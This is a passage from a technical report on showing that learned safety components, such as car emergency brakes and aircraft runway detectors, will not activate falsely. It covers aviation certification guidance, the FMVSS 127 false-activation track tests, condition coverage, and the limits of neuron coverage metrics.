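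A toy version of the emergency brake shows the effect. Suppose that it has two inputs, the strength of the radar return and the apparent height of the object, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and brakes if the score exceeds 0.5. Here are two possible outcomes of training:

| Object | Radar return | Height | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.4 |
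|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.8 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Steel plate | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Both versions use the same code. Tests with an empty road and with a car execute every line, take the decision both ways and satisfy MC/DC, and both versions pass. However, the version with weights 0.7 and 0.4 also brakes for the steel plate, and the coverage report does not show this. A test with a plate would find the problem, but someone would first have to think of including one. With conventional code, coverage can lead engineers to a function they had not thought of.

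Formulas with hand-picked coefficients have the same weakness, and plenty of certified software contains them. But an engineer chose each coefficient for a reason and can defend it in a review, which isn't possible with a million weights.

SAE International and EUROCAE described the gaps in existing standards in a statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this statement and an earlier industry report concluded that traditional methods were not sufficient on their own. Collins Aerospace went further in its slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), accepting that a learned component "may still contain surprises". It proposed surrounding the component with monitors that switch to a safe alternative, an approach that the standard ASTM F3269 describes for unmanned aircraft.

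### Learning assurance

EASA's concept paper describes another approach, learning assurance. Developers take planned, systematic steps to find and correct errors in the learning process until they have adequate confidence that the component meets its requirements and performs well on new inputs. EASA lists the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges its guidance addresses.

Data partly replaces the low-level requirements of DO-178C. Developers must define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, check the data against those definitions, and document which data and training runs produced each version of the model. A reviewer can then trace the requirement "do not report a runway where there is only a motorway" to a set of motorway images. But while a coverage report shows which lines of code the tests never executed, nothing in this process similarly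 shows which conditions are missing from the data. If the developers never thought of motorways, the data requirements will omit them, and the dataset may still pass every check.

Developers must also test the model on independent data and provide "quantifiable generalization bounds", in the phrase of Bezzecchi and colleagues. Such a bound limits how much worse the model can perform on new inputs than on the data already seen. One of the simplest applies to a fixed model and n test images, drawn independently from the conditions of use. With probability at least 1 − δ,

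$$E \le \hat{E} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where Ê is the error rate on the test images and E is the true error rate. With 10,000 images and δ at 5 per cent, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. To shrink it to 0.01 points would take about 150 million images. Tighter bounds exist, especially for models that make few errors.

But such a bound applies to the average error over all images. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a motorway that looks like a runway, and the network gets every one of these wrong. This adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average error, and a test set of 10,000 images would contain about one such motorway. To support the claim that the detector will not report a motorway as a runway, developers need a separate bound for motorways, based on enough images of them.

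EASA also expects evidence that the model is robust to noise, small changes to the input, and adverse conditions. Developers must show that moving the trained model to the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behaviour. For example, suppose a runway detector discards any detection that scores below 0.695, and the flight computer rounds scores to the nearest multiple of 1/128. A false detection that scored 0.693 on the training computer would score 0.6953 on the flight computer, so the aircraft would act on it.

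Once the system is in service, developers can use recorded data to monitor its safety, and investigators can use it after an incident. Developers can also monitor whether the system has left its operational design domain (ODD). Where people cannot fully understand the model's internal logic, EASA expects further measures to reduce the remaining risk.

Under DO-178C, developers look for unexplained functions and remove them, whereas under learning assurance they measure how well the model performs on data they have reason to think is representative. These measurements provide evidence that false activations are rare in the conditions sampled, which supports a probabilistic claim much better than a claim that the component will never activate falsely.

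Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's AI programme manager as saying that the agency will initially accept only applications in which the learned component contains no items at level A or B. The model must also learn offline from labelled examples, so it cannot change in flight. Being part of a larger system does not by itself lower a network's level.

### European rules in preparation

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA describes its objectives as neither definitive nor detailed. EASA took the first step towards formal rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them.

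In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA explained how the framework applies in practice. The developer declares an operational domain, and the authority may ask where its boundaries lie and what the system should not be used for. To assess robustness, the authority may ask whether the validation evidence includes abnormal and edge-case conditions. It may also ask how monitoring will detect unexpected behaviour, declining performance or data drift after the system enters service. EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system.

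These questions would help someone review a claim that a component will not act, particularly the question about what the system should not be used for. But they don't set a maximum rate of false detections, so the developer has to propose a figure and defend it, as with ISO/PAS 8800.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that it closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses to the comments or its second proposal, which was planned for 2026 and would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until EASA publishes that proposal, designers of aircraft systems will not know exactly how the general specifications will enter the rules for their products.

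In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which it says extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. The new issue also considers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. This makes it harder to support a claim that a component will not act, because there may be nobody present to reject a false output.

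### The joint industry standard

An industry committee that SAE and EUROCAE set up in 2019 is writing a standard for learned components, intended to do what DO-178C does for software. The standard is numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a set of slides, describes the seventh draft. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management, but only for assurance levels up to C and for models that learn from labelled data and do not change in service.

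The draft keeps the existing standards and adds a layer between them. Engineers still carry out a functional hazard assessment and develop the system under ARP4754B. They then define a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. This is close to what this report calls a learned component. The constituent has its own requirements, data, training, validation and verification. Once the model is finished, engineers implement it in software or hardware under the usual standards, including DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that checking each software or hardware item separately cannot show whether the model still behaves as it did at the end of training. Engineers have to check that after integration.

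The committee treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with meeting stated performance thresholds and accepting some error. These positions are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its performance requirement. A detector that is allowed to report a false runway in one image per thousand is then still correct when it makes that error. The system around it must tolerate the error, so engineers need to work out what error rate the safety objective allows.

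The standard, ED-324, is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened a 45-day public consultation on 1 August. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

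### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual applications. It published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI in aircraft in 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers following the roadmap should use existing certification processes unless these are clearly inadequate, start with low-criticality functions, and use models that do not learn in service. Where existing methods do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method of compliance for that project and record it in an "issue paper".

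Collins Aerospace went through this process with a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function uses a compact neural network in place of a calculation that needs more computing power. Collins documented the network's design, ODD, data, training, and test results against its requirements. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the rules for several types of equipment.

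Collins chose a function at level D, where the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. At that level, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor a link from the code to low-level requirements. The case therefore shows that the FAA will accept evidence from data and tests for a neural network, but the FAA did not have to decide what replaces the parts of DO-178C that don't work for neural networks, as it would at level C and above.

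The FAA also objects to the emphasis of ARP6983 on the development process, and wants more evaluation of the model that will actually fly. Hawkins's candidate networks, which share the same development records, show why this is a good objection. The FAA has told industry that it expects requirements, and evidence from the deployed system, for six characteristics:

- precision, or how closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data
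- behaviour, both intended and unintended
- expected error in use
- confidence in the calculated output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data across all valid inputs

The FAA defines unintended behaviour as the model's output for inputs outside its ODD. If the ODD excludes fog, detecting a runway that isn't there is unintended behaviour in fog but an error in the intended behaviour on a clear day. An error rate measured in clear weather is little evidence of how often the model will make this mistake in fog.

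EASA worries more about timing, because it needs the joint standard to support its own rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for manufacturers in Europe and the United States, warn that separate approval processes would duplicate work and could make some systems too expensive to develop. They want regulators to recognise each other's findings and run joint pilot projects.

Research for the FAA does not suggest that a solution for the highest levels is close. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) evaluates current verification and validation methods, along with monitors and contingency plans. It recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, and concludes that safety-critical use needs "significant advancements". The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so its findings may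 not reflect the latest methods.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, explore an alternative. Their hypothetical system uses three cameras and neural networks to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line after touchdown. A conventional flight management system and autopilot then steer. The researchers assume level A in order to test their method, which builds a safety argument around three "overarching properties":

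- Intent: the specified behaviour is what people actually need.
- Correctness: the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product beyond the specified behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Of the three properties, innocuity is the closest to a claim that a component will not act. In conventional software, engineers can identify a routine that no requirement needs and argue that it is harmless. A neural network has no such separate part to examine, because the same weights produce both wanted and unwanted outputs. The argument has to rest on the network's behaviour under foreseeable conditions and on the protection that the rest of the system provides. Paul and colleagues say that the FAA and NASA are considering the three properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. Their report is not FAA policy,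 and they acknowledge that the approach needs further work.

### What an applicant can get approved

In the United States, an applicant with a fixed neural network can seek approval through an issue paper. The Collins case is a precedent at level D, but only for the method of compliance, so each new product still needs its own evidence. The FAA intends to move to more critical functions as it gains experience.

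In Europe, an applicant can work under a special condition, which EASA uses for features that existing rules do not cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* has covered machine learning since April 2022, and the concept paper supplies the detailed objectives. Level C is the highest that EASA will initially consider, so levels A and B are excluded. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but the list of recent AI activities that EASA gave Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026 includes no approved product.

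A car's emergency brake with a similar network would not go through these processes, because cars follow different rules. If the system were on an aircraft and a false activation could kill everyone on board, its designers would have no agreed standard for relying on the network alone. They could try to assign the level A duty to a conventional part that limits or blocks the network's output, which ARP4754B permits if the parts are independent enough. The evidence that the system will not act would then have to come mostly from the conventional part, for which DO-178C still works.

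## Track tests for false activation

The most direct way to find out whether a steel plate triggers a car's automatic emergency brake is to drive the car over one on a test track. The US standard for these brakes, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, includes two tests of this kind. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, adopted the standard in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year and reduce the harm from 24,321 non-fatal injuries. Most of the standard is about making the brake act when it should, but the two false-activation tests check whether it acts when it should not.

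### What happens on the track

In the first test, the car drives over a steel plate that lies flat in the middle of its path, with the longer side pointing along the road. In the second, the pass-through test, the car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles that stand side by side, with 4.5 m between their nearest front wheels. Both tests take place in daylight at 80 km/h, and testers run each one with and without braking by the driver. The eCFR text times each step by how long the car would take to reach the plate or the dummies:

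| Time left | Distance at 80 km/h | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | 111 m | Starts to hold a steady speed and a straight course |
| 2.1 s | 47 m | Releases the accelerator, if the run includes manual braking |
| 1.1 s | 24 m | Applies the brake, if the run includes manual braking |

In the runs with manual braking, a controller presses the pedal far enough to slow the car at an average of 0.4 g without help from the emergency brake. These runs are necessary because an emergency brake also adds force if the driver brakes too gently. Without them, the tests could miss a system that does not brake for the plate while the driver does nothing, but brakes hard when the driver touches the pedal because it uses pedal input as confirmation of danger.

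In both tests, the 0.25 g limit applies to the peak deceleration that automatic braking adds to the driver's own. If the driver's braking accounts for 0.4 g, the car may reach almost 0.65 g. This sum is approximate, because 0.4 g is an average and the limit applies to a peak. The controller may also overshoot its target by up to 20 per cent for a quarter of a second. To judge a result close to the limit, the tester needs to know the peak deceleration the pedal alone would have caused, but the standard gives no separate procedure for measuring it.

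The limit does not restrict how long the car may brake. If a car gave a warning 5 seconds before the plate and then braked at a steady 0.24 g, it would stop after about 105 m, just short of the plate, without exceeding the limit. The standard treats a stop before the plate as a completed run, although a tester might reject the run because the car had not held its speed. A manufacturer is unlikely to sell such a car, but one that brakes less is plausible. Braking at 0.2 g for 2 seconds slows the car by 14 km/h and passes the test.

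### Why a plate and a gap are difficult

Radar measures distance and closing speed well, but many automotive radars measure height poorly. A plate on the road and a parked car both approach at the speed of the moving car, so the radar can't use closing speed to distinguish them. It can use height, but the difference is small. If the radar is half a metre above the road, a plate 47 m away is only about 0.6 degrees below its horizontal line of sight, while the back of a parked car may be level with it.

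A camera does not receive a strong reflection from the metal plate, but the shallow viewing angle makes the plate hard to identify. Suppose the camera is 1.3 m above the road and has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view. From 47 m, the plate appears as a strip about 90 pixels wide and 4 pixels high, which a network has to classify as either something flat or the shadow under a vehicle. At 24 m, the strip is about 13 pixels high and easier to classify, but a car travelling at 80 km/h needs about 27 m to stop, even if it brakes at 9 m/s² without delay.

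Developers can require both sensors to detect an obstacle before the car brakes. This should prevent many false activations for plates, but the car may then fail to brake for a stopped lorry when glare blinds the camera. FMVSS 127 limits how much developers can suppress braking this way, because the car must also stop for a stationary dummy vehicle.

In the pass-through test, by contrast, both objects are real vehicles, and the system only has to recognise that the car will pass between them. From 111 m away, the gap between them spans about 2.3 degrees. A radar that cannot separate two reflections this close together may report a single object between them, directly in the car's path.

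Even with perfect sensors, the system must predict where the car is going. If the car is turning slightly at a rate ω and the system assumes that it will continue to turn, the predicted position after t seconds shifts sideways by about

$$d \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v\, \omega\, t^2$$

where v is the speed and ω is in radians per second. The test allows the car to turn at up to 1 degree per second, which a driver can easily do while correcting the steering. A car 1.8 m wide has 1.35 m to spare on each side of the gap. The table shows the last moment at which a car could begin to brake at 9 m/s² and still stop before a stationary object, and how far a turn of 1 degree per second shifts the predicted position over that time.

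| Speed | Latest time to start braking | Sideways shift in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 1.2 s before the object | 0.3 m |
| 100 km/h | 1.5 s | 0.6 m |
| 145 km/h | 2.2 s | 1.8 m |

At 80 km/h, the predicted path still fits through the gap. At 145 km/h, it runs into one of the dummies, although the driver is about to straighten the wheel and will miss both. The shift grows with the cube of the speed because, at higher speeds, the decision to brake must come earlier and the car travels further in each second. FMVSS 127 requires emergency brakes to operate at speeds up to 145 km/h, though they need not prevent every collision at that speed. It tests for false activation only at 80 km/h.

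### What the two tests leave out

The standard examines missed activations over a much wider range of conditions than false activations:

| | Tests in which the car must avoid a collision | Tests for false activation |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | A stopped, slower or braking vehicle ahead; a pedestrian who crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it | A steel plate; a gap between two vehicles |
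| Speed | For a stopped vehicle, any speed from 10 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes; for pedestrians, ranges that reach 65 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Light | Daylight, and also darkness for many of the pedestrian tests | Daylight |

This imbalance matters when a developer changes a detection threshold. Suppose a car keeps hitting the pedestrian dummy in the night test, then passes after the developer lowers the night-time threshold for detecting pedestrians. If the car now also brakes at night for roadside bins and signs, neither false-activation test will reveal it, because both take place in daylight and neither includes an object that resembles a pedestrian.

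The rules for the track also exclude some likely causes of false braking. Truck drivers who commented on an earlier proposal for heavy vehicles reported false activations caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Cars may have different sensors, but FMVSS 127 could not reveal either fault in a car because its test course is straight and passes under no bridges or overhead signs. Apart from the test objects, nothing stationary may be within 7.4 m of the car's path on either side. Testers may not drive towards a low sun, the sensors must be clean, and the road must have no large cracks or dips.

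These exclusions make a result easier to reproduce. If a car brakes at the plate while a guardrail reflects the radar signal and the sun shines into the camera, engineers will not know which of the three caused the braking. But drivers encounter these conditions together, and the standard prohibits manufacturers from offering a control that turns off the required functions, except in police vehicles and a few special modes, such as one for towing. A driver whose car repeatedly brakes at the same plate will therefore have to take another route or persuade the manufacturer to fix the fault.

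### The rule's current status

NHTSA estimates that about 90 per cent of the light vehicles built in 2022 had automatic emergency braking, largely because 20 manufacturers had promised in 2016 to fit it. Congress ordered a mandatory standard in 2021, and NHTSA proposed one in June 2023 that already included two false-activation tests. NHTSA received over 1,000 comments before it issued the final rule.

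Manufacturers then asked NHTSA to reconsider. The agency responded with *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), which clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and removed some unnecessary wording. None of these changes affects the limit on false activation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The court suspended the case the following month while the government reviewed the rule (National Law Review, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

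Under the current standard, large manufacturers must comply for vehicles built from 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers have another year. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move these dates to September 2031 and September 2032. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The 2029 date remains in force unless NHTSA adopts a final rule changing it.

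NHTSA has proposed delaying the automatic emergency braking deadline to 2031, as CollisionWeek correctly reports, but several other reports describe the delay as settled. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that NHTSA has extended the deadline, and Land Line also treats the 2031 date as final. The mistake is understandable because NHTSA's own press release is headlined *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, although its text refers to a proposed rule.

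NHTSA cites missed activations as a reason for the delay. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency was more optimistic in 2024, when it noted that many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided the dummies, even at speeds above those in its test procedures at the time. Both findings come from tests in which the cars should brake, so they don't measure how often the same cars brake without cause.

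The industry argues that the standard will also cause unwanted braking. The head of the Alliance said that without substantial changes it would make cars unpredictable and erratic to drive, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The group is suing to block the rule, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because a car that must avoid hitting a vehicle at higher speeds has to brake earlier, on weaker evidence. In its release, NHTSA describes no change to the two false-activation tests or the 0.25 g limit, but it requests data on false braking and on the risks of unexpected braking, which would help to show whether the industry is right.

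The delay would apply to the whole standard, including the limit on false activation. If NHTSA adopts its proposal, large manufacturers will have two more years to sell cars that brake hard at the plate without breaching FMVSS 127.

### What a pass shows

A failed run, such as one in which the car adds 0.4 g of braking at the plate, disproves the claim that the brake never fires at plates. Engineers can then repeat the run to look for the cause. Because the run involves the whole car, it can also expose a fault in the post-processing or the brake controller. Developers can repeat the test after every software update to check that a change meant to help pedestrians has not made the car brake at plates again.

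A pass shows only that this car, with this software, did not brake hard at a plate of this size at 80 km/h on a clear day. Repeating the run adds limited evidence. A system that brakes falsely at one plate in a hundred has a 90 per cent chance of passing ten independent runs, and runs at the same plate on the same afternoon are far from independent, so they provide even less evidence.

Manufacturers also know the test scenes years in advance. One developer might train a network on plates of many sizes, in rain and at night. Another might record the standard plate a thousand times on a dry test track and add those recordings to the training data. Both cars could pass, but the second might still brake at a smaller plate with a raised edge. The second developer may not have intended to cheat, because adding examples of a known failure is an ordinary way to improve a network. An assessor could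 tell the two cars apart from records of the training data, but not from the test result.

Testers may choose any available setting for cruise control, collision warnings and regenerative braking, and any temperature from 0 to 40 °C, so a car that ignores the plate only when the driver has selected late warnings can fail. But the speed, the size of the plate and the width of the gap are fixed within small tolerances, and a developer could most easily tune a system to these features.

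One reason for precise tests is that federal law requires vehicle standards to be objective. Manufacturers also certify their own cars, so they need to know what counts as a pass. But a range can be just as objective as a single value. In the test with a stopped vehicle, the tester may choose any speed from 10 to 80 km/h, and a manufacturer has to design for all of them. NHTSA could do the same in the false-activation tests, for example by allowing any gap from 3.5 to 6 m and any plate from a stated range of sizes. Manufacturers would find it harder to tune a system to such a test, but it would still leave out bridges, curves and darkness.

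In its 2024 rule, NHTSA also discussed two alternatives to the false-activation requirements: documents showing that the manufacturer had followed a process standard, and mandatory data storage. The documents would have the usual limits of process evidence. Stored data could show what led to a false activation on a real road, but only afterwards. The adopted standard requires neither, so a manufacturer can meet the false-activation requirements with the two track tests alone. To support a claim about steel plates in general, developers would have to run their own tests with different plates, speeds, light and surroundings, and justify the combinations they chose.

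## Coverage of conditions, data and network behaviour

A claim that a component will not act under condition C applies to all of C. If a car passes 500 test runs over the standard steel plate, the developer still has to show which parts of C those runs covered, because the runs may provide almost no evidence about wet plates or plates on a bend.

Developers can now generate large numbers of tests automatically, but according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), this gives little assurance without an argument that the tests are adequate. The paper proposes judging adequacy against the system's specifications and hazards. For an emergency brake, an assessor would check whether the tests included the known causes of false braking, dangerous combinations of conditions, and situations near the limits of what the system can handle.

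### Counting combinations of conditions

To measure how much of C the tests have reached, developers describe it with a list of parameters and give each one a few values. For the steel plate, a list of ten might look like this:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Midday, low sun, dusk, night |
| Road surface | Dry, damp, wet, icy |
| Plate size | Small, standard, long, several together |
| Plate edge | Flush, ramped, slightly raised, bent |
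| Speed | 30, 50, 80, 110 km/h |
| Position in lane | Left, centre, right, across the whole lane |
| Road shape | Straight, left bend, right bend, crest |
| Roadside | Empty, guardrail, parked cars, cones |
| Overhead | Nothing, bridge, sign, cables |
| Driver | Passive, brakes gently, brakes firmly, steers |

Ten conditions with four possible values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At ten minutes a run, testing them all on a track open day and night would take about 20 years.

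Software testers often use pairwise testing instead, in which every pair of values appears together in at least one test. They assume that most faults depend on only one or two values. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each test contains 45 of them, so the developers need at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests. They can achieve exactly 16 only with five or fewer four-valued parameters, so ten parameters take a few more. The same calculation gives a lower bound for larger groups:

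| Tests include every combination of | Combinations to cover | Lower bound on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two parameters | 720 | 16 |
| Three parameters | 7,680 | 64 |
| Four parameters | 53,760 | 256 |
| All ten | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Pairwise tests can miss a fault that occurs only when three parameters take particular values together. Suppose the brake fires only when there is a low sun, a wet surface and a guardrail. Any three parameters have 64 combinations of values, and a pairwise set of 30 tests can include at most 30 of them. The developers could report full pairwise coverage without testing the combination that triggers the brake.

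Each value in the list also stands for a range. In conventional software, a line such as "if the road is wet" treats all wet roads alike, so one test of that line may be enough. A network has no such line, and it may brake for a plate when the sun is 4 degrees above the horizon but not when it is at 8 degrees. Unless a mathematical proof can cover the whole range, developers need many tests for each combination, which quickly offsets the reduction in tests from pairwise testing.

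### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Experts usually list the parameters of an operational design domain (ODD), and their ranges, before development begins. They find it harder to say how the parameters depend on one another, such as how an aircraft's landing speed changes with the weather. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) derives the ODD from recorded data instead.

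They treat each recorded state as a point with one coordinate per parameter, and give it an affinity function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. It falls more slowly for points with close neighbours than for isolated ones. The functions combine into a single score for any condition x:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using held-out valid records, so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of such records. If the developers know of states outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby functions until those states score well below the threshold.

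The researchers tried this on data for the vertical and horizontal parts of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part, then checked the results against each part's known domain using a million validation points. Over 99 per cent of the points that the method accepted were inside the known domain. But with the threshold set to exclude 10 per cent of valid records, the method accepted only 59 per cent of the validation points that were inside the vertical domain and 46 per cent of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of either domain.

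Developers can use those gaps to plan tests, because they show where experts expect the system to work but nobody has collected data. Using the derived domain in place of C would be a mistake. If a fleet has never recorded a wet plate at night, the derived domain will probably leave it out, and tests can cover the whole domain without including one. Christensen and colleagues warn that their method shows where the data are dense, which may include unsafe conditions, and that the result is only one piece of evidence in a larger safety case.

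### Complete and representative data

A test set is complete if it contains every relevant kind of scene, and representative if it contains them in the proportions that occur in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why a complete test set can still misestimate accuracy in use. Suppose an image classifier is right for 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. With the proportions of cats and dogs found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Both test sets are complete, but neither has the German proportions, so neither gives the accuracy a German customer would get.

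Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial tests for the same reason, since they ignore how often each combination occurs. But a purely representative set has the opposite problem, because it contains few examples of rare conditions. Suppose a brake has these rates of false activation at steel plates:

| Condition | Share of plates met in use | False activations per plate |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 60% | 0.1% |
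| Wet, day | 15% | 0.5% |
| Dry, night | 20% | 0.2% |
| Wet, night | 5% | 4% |

Wet nights cause more than half of all false activations, but a representative set of 1,000 plates would include only 50 wet plates at night, with about two false activations among them. If the developers instead test 250 plates in each condition, they can expect about ten false activations on wet nights and will measure that rate more accurately. The simple average over this balanced set is 1.2 per cent, which is too high. Weighting each condition's rate by its share of use gives the correct average of 0.375 per cent. Wiesbrock's two testers could have corrected their results in the same way.

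Wiesbrock obtains the weights by adding probabilities to an ontology, which is a structured description of the objects in the operating domain, their attributes and their relations. Nobody could list the probability of every combination, so the modeller gives the overall frequency of each value and describes the main dependencies with simple functions, and an algorithm calculates the rest. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on obstacle detection for automated trains.

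The answer depends on how accurate those frequencies are. If 10 per cent of plates in use are wet and seen at night, and 55 per cent are dry and seen in daytime, the average in the table rises to 0.57 per cent. An assessor should therefore ask for the rate in each condition as well as the average.

### Scenes that resemble a trigger

Even a large representative dataset may contain few of the scenes most likely to cause a false activation. Developers therefore collect hard negatives, which are examples that resemble the detector's target but are something else. These include steel plates, shadows under bridges and guardrails on bends for an emergency brake, and motorways and taxiways for a runway detector.

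Developers can find scenes that cause false braking by running the detector on recordings of ordinary driving and keeping those in which it would have braked although the road was clear. This is efficient, but it finds only the current network's mistakes. A retrained network may stop misclassifying plates as cars but start misclassifying cones as pedestrians. Developers therefore also need examples chosen independently of the network, from the hazard analysis or drivers' complaints.

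Such a collection can cover less than its size suggests. Two thousand video frames may show only 12 different plates, and if frames of one plate appear in both the training and test sets, the network may pass because it has memorised that stretch of road. Developers can prevent this by splitting the data by place instead of by frame. The error rate on hard negatives is also not an estimate of the rate on the road, because the developers chose those scenes for their difficulty. The collection is useful mainly for comparing versions of a network and finding which kinds of object still cause errors.

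### Coverage inside the network

People choose the parameters in a list of conditions, and a network may respond to features that none of them thought of. Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage inside the network, much as DO-178C measures which lines of code have run. The first such measure was neuron coverage, introduced by *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. For a test set T and a network with neurons N,

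$$NC(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\; f(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

where f(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x. A single input usually takes only some of the neurons above the threshold. In the DeepXplore experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks.

The measure can also be very easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100 per cent coverage, and reports that there was still unusual behaviour to find after full coverage. For example, the toy brake that multiplies radar return by 0.7 and height by 0.4 has only one neuron. A single car activates it, so the tests reach full coverage without including a steel plate.

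For neuron coverage to support a claim of non-action, test sets with higher coverage should find more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tests this by grouping misclassified images into clusters and counting each cluster as one fault. The researchers drew 60 random test sets of each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. For four of the networks, with five sizes each, the correlation between neuron coverage and faults found was statistically significant in only 2 of 20 cases. At the usual 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce about one. A measure of how varied the images were did better in the same 20 cases, but its correlations were still weak, from 0.25 to 0.39.

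In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) used four datasets and nine models to test whether test inputs that raise coverage are more useful for retraining. They divided generated images into those that increased coverage and those that did not, retrained models on each group, and found no significant difference in quality. Methods that use the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the error, found more failures than methods guided by coverage. However, retraining on the failures found by one kind of method did not repair those found by the other, so a developer who used only gradients would miss some real failures.

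Later measures are more elaborate but have their own problems. Neural Coverage, from 2023, measures how widely the outputs of neurons vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can reduce it. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100, but two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lower it to 62.5. The designers avoid this by ignoring any test that does not raise the value, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the value varied by up to 10.42 per cent. Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

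In another experiment, Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants, networks with deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them. A set of slightly altered images, which the designers of Neural Coverage had ranked as the weaker test, exposed 46. Kim and colleagues argue that breadth and the ability to find faults are different qualities, so they do not conclude that coverage is useless. A set of extreme cases could find many faults while leaving most normal cases untested.

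This is a fair defence of coverage as a measure of breadth, but it doesn't help much with steel plates. Nobody can say which neurons the tests must activate to cover wet plates at night. Very low neuron coverage may be a sign that the tests are too similar, but high coverage is not a reason to believe that the brake will stay off.

### Searching for a counterexample

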